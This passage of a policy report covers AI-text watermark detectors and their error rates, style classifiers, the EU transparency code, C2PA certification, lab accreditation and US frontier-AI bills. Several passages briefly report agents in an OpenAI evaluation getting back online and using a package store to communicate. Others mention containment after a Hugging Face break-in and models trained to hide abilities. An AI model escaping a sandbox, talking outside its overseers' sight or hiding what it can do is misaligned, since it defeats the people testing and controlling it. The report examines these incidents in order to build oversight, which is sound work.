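| 10% | 80% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% | 17% | 1% | 170 | 90 | 65% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 1% | 17% | 1% | 17 | 99 | 15% |
| 1% | 53% | 0.1% | 53 | 10 | 84% |

The stricter threshold misses 27 more marked essays but avoids 89 false alarms, so a university that might punish someone should prefer it. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) considered even a 1% false-positive rate unlikely to be good enough for education. At that rate, a student who never uses AI and hands in 50 essays during a degree has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

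A detector can help estimate how many texts are marked even when its flags are a poor basis for accusing anyone. In the pile with 1% marked, the university sees 179 flags, or 1.79% of the essays, and can't tell which 80 are right. It can still estimate the share of marked essays by subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the 80% detection rate and the false-positive rate. The result, (1.79 − 1) / (80 − 1), is 1%, which is the true share. The margin of error from chance is about a third of a percentage point either way, provided that both rates hold for these essays.

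A detector that answers only yes or no, as OpenAI's text detector does, also leaves out useful information. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an essay from the 1% pile that barely passes the threshold has about a 10% chance of carrying a mark, while one with a score of 4 has about a 96% chance. A standard should therefore require detectors to give expert users the score, the threshold and the measured error rates for texts of similar length.

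### What each result supports

Even a correct flag shows only that a company's system chose enough of the words to trigger it. Anthropic explains that its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Proofreading alone could also trigger a flag, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned in August, though light corrections rarely would.

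The longer an essay is, the smaller the share of AI text needed to flag it. With the simple green-list scheme from the previous section, the average score of a 400-token essay reaches the 1% threshold when the AI system has chosen about 58% of the tokens. In a 2,000-token essay, 26% is enough. A flag on a long essay could therefore mean that a student wrote three-quarters of it and had an AI system rewrite the introduction. The EU's transparency code allows companies to report how much of a text their system produced and where. This would help, but a detector can't reliably judge a passage of only a few sentences.

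A missing mark is as weak a sign of human work in text as it is in pictures. If 1,000 of the 10,000 essays carry the company's mark and another 2,000 come from AI systems with a different watermark or none, 24% of the unflagged essays are AI-generated, compared with 30% of all the essays. OpenAI's public image tool therefore draws no definite conclusion when it finds no signal.

Some wordings that the evidence supports, and some that it doesn't, are:

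| Result | Justified statement | Unjustified statement |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark found | "The detector found this company's mark. It also flags about 1% of texts without one." | "AI wrote this essay." |
| No text watermark found | "The detector did not find this company's mark." | "A person wrote this essay." |
| OpenAI's mark found in an image | "The image carries a signal that OpenAI's tools add." | "The image is misleading", or "Nobody has edited it since." |
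| Flag from a program that judges style | "The text resembles AI-generated text." | "The text carries an AI watermark." |

The third row is based on OpenAI's help page. OpenAI adds that a result does not identify who made the content or why. The mark could also be forged.

Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to present results clearly and, where feasible, to state whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. They do not define clarity numerically, but companies may test their wording on a panel of users. A standard could require this test. For example, a laboratory could show "no mark found" to 200 people and reject the wording if more than 10% concluded that a person had written the text.

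### Students, non-native speakers and disabled users

A watermark can't show whether someone broke a rule. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* describes a researcher who is not a native English speaker and asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The researcher's paper carries the same watermark as a list of generic productivity tips that Claude wrote without help. So does the work of a student with dyslexia who has permission to use AI for rewriting. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reported OpenAI's concern that marking text could harm non-English speakers.

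People who use AI with permission are also easier to detect, because they have no reason to disguise it. Suppose 500 students use AI with permission and leave the wording unchanged, while another 500 break the rules and then replace a quarter of the words. If the detection rates are 80% and 17%, the detector flags 400 students in the first group and 85 in the second. It also flags 90 of the other 9,000 students by mistake. Only 85 of the 575 flagged students, or 15%, broke the rules, even though 84% of the flags correctly identify watermarked text.

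A university should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. Drafts, notes and a document's editing history can show how an essay developed, and a conversation can show whether the student understands it. Running the detector again adds no evidence, because the same text and key give the same score.

The student may not be able to run the detector. Educational organisations can apply for access to Anthropic's text detector, but the company's list of eligible groups doesn't include individual students. The Next Web reported the investor Bill Gurley's objection that a company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor" when only it can read its mark.

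Under the EU code, a user can download a signed copy of the result with a hash of the submitted content, the identity of the detector and the time. A student can use this to check that the university tested the right version of an essay and did not alter the result. But the code does not require the copy to include the score or the error rates, which the student would need to challenge the result. These details will matter outside universities too. In *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, ArentFox Schiff says watermarks could become evidence in disputes about authorship.

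### Who may use the detectors

The code's commitments on detection are more specific than its commitments on error rates. Signatories promise to:

- provide a detector for every kind of mark they use, as a public specification, a program or an online service;
- make it free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the service is expensive to run;
- give regulators, the media, researchers, schools and civil society groups free access without a volume limit;
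- delete submitted content immediately after the check;
- make any replacement detector at least as good as the old one and able to read the old marks.

A company that closes without a replacement has to give its detector to the authorities. This is valuable because marked pictures and texts may circulate for decades. Companies that build on someone else's model can use the supplier's detector. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that many of them will need their supplier's help to comply.

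In general, if the public may see the content, the public must be able to use the detector. Watermarks in plain text are less reliable, so a company may restrict their detector to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods become the norm. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this exception.

| Company | Text | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case | Public web tool for images and audio, with an interface for developers |
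| Anthropic | Private preview for eligible organisations and some business customers | Public checker for Content Credentials in files |

Anthropic plans to expand access to its text detector over time. According to Rijo, OpenAI has kept its own off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives. Restricting access protects people from careless accusations. As with image watermarks, it also hinders attackers but makes the detector's errors harder for outsiders to find.

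The detection method also affects privacy. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a tool that runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. This is possible because checking a signature requires only a public key. Checking Claude's text watermark requires a secret key, so the user has to send the text to Anthropic's service, which may be unacceptable for a leaked document.

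### One text and ten companies

Each company's detector finds only marks made with its own key, so a newsroom may have to run ten of them. To keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, each detector then needs a rate of about 0.1%. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector that would catch 80% of marked texts if run alone would then catch 53%. Even after running all ten, as Srinivasan pointed out, the newsroom couldn't be sure it had tried the right one.

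Signatories to the EU code have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors work together. Bontcheva and colleagues offer three main ways to do this, and companies may propose another that works equally well.

With **a common access method**, every company's detector accepts the same form of request, so one website can send a text to all of them and combine the answers. This is probably the easiest option to build because companies keep their own watermarks and keys. But the text may go to ten companies instead of one, and the problem of multiple false positives remains.

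A **signpost** is a second, publicly readable mark in the content that identifies which detector to use. The newsroom then needs only one secret-key check and can keep the 80% detection rate. A signpost is easier to attack because anyone can read it, and removing it can make the main watermark much harder to find. In text, the signpost also has to use some of the same word choices as the main watermark, which could weaken both. The code does not allow a signpost that makes other watermarks less robust.

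With a shared detector, a group of companies runs a single service that any other signatory can join. If the members keep separate keys, the service has to check the text against each one. If they share a key, one check is enough, but a single leak would expose every member's watermark. A plain shared mark also wouldn't show which company's system produced the text.

Cryptographers have proposed a more ambitious solution called public-key detection. The AI company uses a private key to hide a digital signature in the words. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but they can't use that key to forge one. This would let a student or journalist check a text without sending it to anyone.

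The main drawback of public-key detection is that it needs long texts. A common kind of signature has 512 bits. If each token could reliably carry half a bit, the signature would need 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. Ordinary watermarks need less text because the detector only has to find a statistical tendency, whereas a signature normally fails if even one bit is wrong. Error correction can repair some damage but requires more text. Public-key detection is therefore promising for long reports but poorly suited to emails and short answers.

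For now, combining a signpost with a common access method seems the best option. Software could read the signpost first and query other companies only if it was missing. The code already supports this approach by instructing companies not to create unnecessary traffic where a signpost can direct the query.

### Classifiers that look for AI style

Some detectors don't need a mark. A style classifier is a program that developers train on human-written and AI-generated texts until it can tell the two apart. It may learn that AI models overuse certain words or sentence patterns. Anthropic's examples are the word "quietly" and the construction "this isn't X, it's Y".

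Such a classifier needs no help from the AI company, and it can work on text from open-weight models and text that has lost its watermark. This makes it attractive to schools and publishers. Turnitin, which sells software for checking student work, said in 2023 that 98% of its customers had adopted its detector, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*. Axios reports that the newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram's detector into its service.

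A watermark detector with a sound key makes its mistakes more or less at random, but a classifier may repeatedly flag the same people because of how they write. Goedecke notes that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark by accident. Suppose a classifier's average false-positive rate is 1% because it flags 10% of the essays by one student in ten and none by the others. Over 50 essays, an affected student is almost certain to be falsely flagged at least once.

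*GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of them as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, which penalised writers with a smaller vocabulary. Current products use different methods, so the 61% figure doesn't show how accurate they are, but it is a good reason to require separate false-positive rates for non-native speakers and for people who use assistive writing tools.

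OpenAI's 2023 classifier was too weak for practical use. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 10% of the texts checked were AI-written, only 24% of its flags would have been right. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

The best commercial classifiers have since improved greatly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram kept its false-positive rate below 0.5% while catching almost all the AI text in the test. This is better than the published results for textGrain on short passages. However, the test covered particular models and kinds of writing, and both have changed since.

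The EU code is more cautious. It makes detection without marks optional and says such methods were not mature enough in June 2026 to meet the law's requirements. That caution is reasonable for a legal duty, because a company can control the mark it adds but not how closely people's writing resembles its model's output.

A school could use both a watermark detector and a classifier, and act only when both flag an essay. If each has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.01%. Independence is plausible because the watermark detector's errors depend on a secret key, while the classifier's depend on style. But the combination misses AI text from any system without a watermark, and two flags don't show that the student broke a rule.

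### Why new models upset the figures

A classifier's accuracy depends on how strongly the AI text differs from human writing. Suppose it catches 90% of an old model's texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a new model's texts differ from human writing in the same ways but only half as strongly. If the scores for human and AI texts follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate falls to about 30%. The false-positive rate on human texts stays at 1%, so a school that monitors only false accusations won't notice the change.

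Human writing changes too. If people pick up phrases from the AI text they read, a classifier trained on older essays may flag their writing more often. Companies that sell "humanisation" tools, which reword AI text to avoid detection, also adapt them to each new classifier. Watermarks are less sensitive to changes in style, but a new model may put more probability on a single next word, which leaves less room for a mark. Companies should measure both error rates again whenever they release a new model.

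NIST's GenAI programme, which began in 2024, tests generators and detectors against each other. In its text task, some teams build systems that write summaries meant to pass as human work, and others build detectors that score how likely each summary is to be AI-generated. New generators can enter in later rounds, so the tests can keep up as generators change. The people who build the detectors don't make the test material, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising its own developer's examples.

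A common measure in tests of this kind is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. If the scores for AI and human texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half of the AI texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 22% at a rate of 0.1%. The AUC is useful for ranking detectors, but a school needs to know the detection rate at a false-positive rate it can accept.

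A standard could require developers to report that rate for each model tested, along with the test date. It could also make the result expire after six months, or sooner if a widely used new model appears. An independent laboratory would then test the detector on fresh texts from the new model and on human texts the developer had never seen.

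## Checking that a product or laboratory meets the standard

Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing that a product, process or laboratory meets a standard. When a school buys an AI detector because of a laboratory's test results, conformity assessment is meant to give the school a reason to trust the laboratory. The developer, a customer or regulator, or an outside certifier can carry out the assessment.

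| Route | Usual time | What the checker can see | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration by the developer | Days | Everything | None |
| Audit by a customer or regulator | Weeks to months | What a contract or the law allows | Good, unless the customer depends on the supplier |
| Certification by an accredited third party | Months | What the developer agrees to show | Good in principle, but the developer usually pays |

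"Accredited" means that another organisation has checked the certifier's competence. The reader still has to trust the authority at the top, as with the chain of certificates behind a signed picture.

Signing the EU's transparency code is weaker evidence than any of the three, because a company can sign before it has tested anything. The signature proves that the company accepted a list of commitments on a certain date, and a regulator can audit the company against that list. But the signature doesn't prove that a particular picture carries a watermark, that the watermark survives cropping or that the detector rarely makes mistakes.

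### Checking files and the products that sign them

Software can check the format of a Content Credential in about a second, so a thorough test takes little time. If a bug makes an editing program write a faulty record in one file out of 100, a tester who checks 50 files has a 61% chance of missing it. Checking 1,000 files takes about 17 minutes and reduces that chance to less than one in 10,000.

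Such a test can't show whether the program protects its signing key or signs things it shouldn't, so C2PA's conformance programme assesses whole products. A company that makes a camera, an image generator or an editing program submits sample files and a description of the product's security. If the product passes, C2PA puts it on a public list with one of two assurance levels, the higher of which requires stronger protection for the key. The company can then get a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. A reader's software checks the trust list automatically, so the reader benefits from the assessment without needing to know about it.

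This gives C2PA a means of enforcement that no testing standard for frontier models has. A product that fails can still sign files, but validators that use the list will report an unknown signer. However, the programme can miss faults like the one in Nikon's Z6 III, because a check of the camera's files and key storage would probably have found nothing wrong. C2PA could catch more of these faults if it paid testers to try to make each product sign something false.

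The programme is also less independent than assessment by a true third party. C2PA writes the specification and runs the assessment, and its steering committee includes companies whose products depend on the result. C2PA has announced Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon, Sony and TikTok as members, alongside founders such as Adobe and Microsoft. Rivals on the committee have some reason to catch one another's faults, but they would all lose if the public stopped trusting the system.

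### Accrediting an evaluation laboratory

An evaluation environment changes whenever someone updates a package or edits a network rule, so an inspector's verdict may be outdated within a day. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July 2026, agents got back online the day after testing restarted. An annual inspection would almost certainly have missed this. It makes more sense to assess how the laboratory works, including whether it repeats its checks after every change and whether staff act on alerts.

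Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a steel laboratory has to show that its staff are competent, that it calibrates its instruments, that its methods suit their purpose and that it manages threats to its impartiality. Assessors from an accreditation body read its records and watch staff carry out tests. Accreditation covers only the methods on a published list, so a laboratory accredited to measure antimony can't use that accreditation to advertise its tests for lead.

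Much of this would suit AI evaluation, particularly the rules on records, uncertainty and impartiality. The main difficulty is calibration. A steel laboratory can check its instruments against a sample with a certified antimony content. Nobody can certify a model's hacking ability in the same way, because better elicitation might always reveal more of it. The nearest substitute for a certified sample is a frozen open-weight model with an agreed score on fixed tasks under fixed settings.

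Accredited laboratories also compare their results by measuring the same thing. A common score for these comparisons is

E = (x − X) / √(U² + U_ref²)

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference result, and U and U_ref are their 95% margins of error. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. Suppose the reference model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks in the reference run and 16 in a new laboratory's run. If half of the variance lies within tasks, each count has a margin of about four, so E is 4/5.7, or 0.7, and the laboratory passes. With 19 successes, E would be 1.2 and it would fail.

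A pass shows that the laboratory can run a fixed test the same way as others, but not that it is good at elicitation, because every participant could use the same mediocre prompt and get the same low score. An accreditation body could test elicitation skill separately by training a model to hide a known ability and asking each laboratory to find it.

#### What happened when institutes ran the same test

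The international network of government AI institutes has held joint testing exercises since November 2024. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to make unsupported statements about a text, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method changed the results, and so did the way hosts had optimised the model. The second, in February 2025, used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the reliability of AI judges also varied by language. The third tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability. The institutes focused on problems with the testing method rather than on the models' scores.

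These exercises are useful evidence because the participants were skilled, wanted to agree and had no model to sell. Commercial laboratories would probably differ more. But the exercises had no agreed correct answer or pass mark, so they could show that institutes disagreed but not which one was right. An accreditation scheme would need to standardise the host, settings and scorer before it could fairly fail a laboratory.

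#### Minimum terms for outside evaluators

A competent laboratory can still produce a weak report if the developer restricts its work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has proposed AEF-1, a short standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. An assessor can check such conditions by reading the contract, for example to see whether the evaluator gets the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, whether it can publish a bad result without the developer's approval, and whether its fee depends on the outcome.

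The scope of the contract matters as much as the evaluator's skill. METR's agreed terms for investigating the July incident left out OpenAI's safeguards, so METR couldn't have judged them however well it investigated. A standard should require every report to list anything the evaluator requested but didn't get.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. This would largely solve the problem of outdated inspections, because a resident examiner can see the environment change. But examiners who spend years in one company may come to share its assumptions, so the government should move them between companies regularly.

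### The American position in December 2026

The United States relies mainly on voluntary arrangements for testing frontier models. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days from June 2 to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

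The maximum of 30 days is about 21 business days, close to the 20 that the EU's code for general-purpose AI gives as an example of adequate time, but a developer can offer less.

The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, Stanciuc reported. The White House had no plans to publish it, and only selected companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). On September 9, a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the president to release it. The framework was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders didn't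 know which models it covered.

Publishing the hacking tasks would spoil the test and could help attackers, but that doesn't justify keeping the whole framework secret. The government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the right of appeal without revealing any tasks. Independent assessors currently can't check a model against the framework because they can't read it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets the definition. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while agencies keep the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. This seems the best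 way to get a second opinion on a classified test, although the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

#### Commitments to hire auditors

On December 3, the White House published dates for commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

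The deadline for hiring auditors therefore comes a month before the deadline for the standards. Each company will have its own standards, so two auditors could approve companies whose controls differ greatly. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, but they improve on the September accord they build on, which had no deadlines.

#### Bills in Congress

Two bills would strengthen NIST's part in both kinds of standard. On June 25, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the US testing center, then called CAISI, into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would prevent a future administration from abolishing it without Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, up from at most $10 million in 2026.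 Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it.

The committee also approved H.R. 8893. According to the House Science Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*, the bill would direct NIST to support research, testing and standards for detecting, authenticating and disclosing the origin of digital content. It could lead to better US tests for watermarks, but it wouldn't require anyone to add watermarks.

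The FRONTIER Act is more ambitious. As introduced in July, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about four months to reach this total. An auditor can use a developer's records to check whether a model exceeds this threshold, unlike the NSA's classified one. However, a more efficient developer could build a dangerous model with less computing power.

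The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations" to check developers' safety work. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have 72 hours to report serious incidents, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

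After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked for language on containing models and for a committee session in September to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A sensible clause would require a result, such as no route from a high-risk test to the internet, and leave the network design to technical standards. If the law required virtual machines, Congress would have to amend it when a better method appeared.

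By December 4, Lori Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table gives the latest dated step for each measure.

| Measure | Who would do the checking | Status |
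|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies, with developers' consent | In force since June 2, 2026 |
| Voluntary testing framework | Federal agencies | Complete in August; unpublished on October 13 |
| Bill to put CAISI into law | The center itself | Approved in committee on June 25 |
| H.R. 8893, content standards | Nobody; it supports research and standards | Approved in committee on June 25 |
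| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Introduced July 23; revised version by December 4 |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers; government approval before release | New in early December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft in early December |

None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the committees have to start over.

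#### Who should employ the verifiers

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models itself. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that competition gives private verifiers a reason to do good work, because developers avoid those with a reputation for being slow, expensive or incompetent. It adds that the Commerce Department can revoke the licence of a verifier that does shoddy work.

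The risk of losing its licence is the only thing that clearly encourages a verifier to be strict. Some developers will prefer a lenient verifier because it can be quick and cheap. Suppose leniency brings a verifier an extra $10 million a year in business, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million. Leniency is then profitable whenever the chance of losing the licence is below 10% a year. The department could raise that chance by retesting a random sample of approved models, or remove the incentive to be lenient by assigning verifiers to developers itself.

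Government testers don't compete for customers, but they need skills and computing power that a $20 million budget will hardly cover. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, a wait that Hashim, one of the Act's supporters, criticises. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. It seems best for private verifiers to do most of the checking and for a well-funded government laboratory to repeat some of it.

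### Models that change faster than standards

Formal standards take years to develop, while developers release new models every few months. ISO's version of Content Credentials, for example, was still a draft after 20 months on a fast track. If a formal standard had set a pass mark on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026, that mark could have been meaningless by the time the standard came into force.

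One way to publish standards faster is to have smaller groups write shorter documents. According to its announcements, C2PA was founded in February 2021, had a draft by September and released its first specification in January 2022. ISO and IEC can also publish technical specifications, which need less agreement than full International Standards, as they did for the overview of AI testing. However, fewer people then examine the text. C2PA had to fix publicly known security flaws in 2024, when products were already using its format.

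In a living test suite, the rules for running and scoring the test stay fixed, while a maintainer replaces tasks that have leaked or become too easy. If the maintainer randomly replaced a quarter of the tasks every three months, only about 32% of the original tasks would remain after a year. Certificates issued in January and December would then be based on largely different tests. Laboratories can partly correct for this by running the same reference model on each version. If the model scores 30% on the old version and 36% on the new one, the new tasks are probably easier. The correction may not hold for a model with different strengths.

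Living suites also give their maintainers considerable power. A maintainer who makes the tasks harder can cause a product to fail without any legislator or standards committee voting on the change. Laws that refer to such a suite should therefore require notice of changes and let developers challenge faulty tasks.

Outcome requirements specify a result and leave the method open. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act of July for setting one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and letting verifiers improve their methods. Testing could adapt faster because Congress would not have to amend the law for each new test. But verifiers would have to make the hardest decision, what counts as "adequate", and two honest verifiers could easily reach different verdicts on the same model.

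Requirements that specify an outcome work much better when an inspector can observe that outcome. An inspector can try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox, or count a detector's false positives given enough sample files, but can't observe that a catastrophe is unlikely. For rare disasters, a standard therefore needs intermediate requirements that an inspector can check, such as isolation, complete records and a tested shutdown, even if those requirements must change often.

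A certificate should also name one build of a model and expire when the developer retrains the model or gives it powerful new tools. Otherwise, even if the standard is up to date, the certificate would remain valid for a product that no longer exists.

### Developers who write their own rules

Developers have strong reasons to influence standards and more staff to send to meetings than most of their critics have. In June 2026, OpenAI published a complete proposal for federal rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the proposal would turn several state laws into federal law, stop states from setting their own rules, and strengthen CAISI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* objects that a few developers write their own safeguards with virtually no oversight. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares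 the present system to students grading their own homework.

Company influence can make rules too strict as well as too weak. A large company may welcome a requirement that costs $5 million a year if it can easily pay and a smaller rival can't. The secret American framework creates a related problem, because the companies that helped review it know what the government will test and newcomers may not.

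People who defend letting developers write the rules usually argue that only developers know enough to do it. For some matters this is correct, and a committee that excluded developers would write worse tests. People outside OpenAI could not have known how its agents used a package store to communicate, and a requirement written without that knowledge might have covered only the container. Google's engineers know best which edits damage SynthID.

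Developers can supply failure cases, review drafts for errors and estimate what a requirement would cost, but somebody else should choose the threshold and check the result. Knowing how a system fails doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk other people should accept. The Washington Examiner piece proposes that CAISI set the acceptable level of risk together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Industry groups object to the cost of outside checks, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports criticism of an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It is fair to shorten an audit or limit it to the most capable models because of cost, but the developer still shouldn't choose the threshold.

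This division of work requires expertise outside the companies. A regulator that can't run the tests itself has to accept the developer's account of what is feasible, and probably of what is safe. Funding for CAISI, access for academic researchers and paid places for public-interest experts on standards committees would help. Standards bodies should also publish each draft with the comments on it and the names of the organisations that made them, so outsiders can see which company asked for a weaker requirement and the reason it gave.
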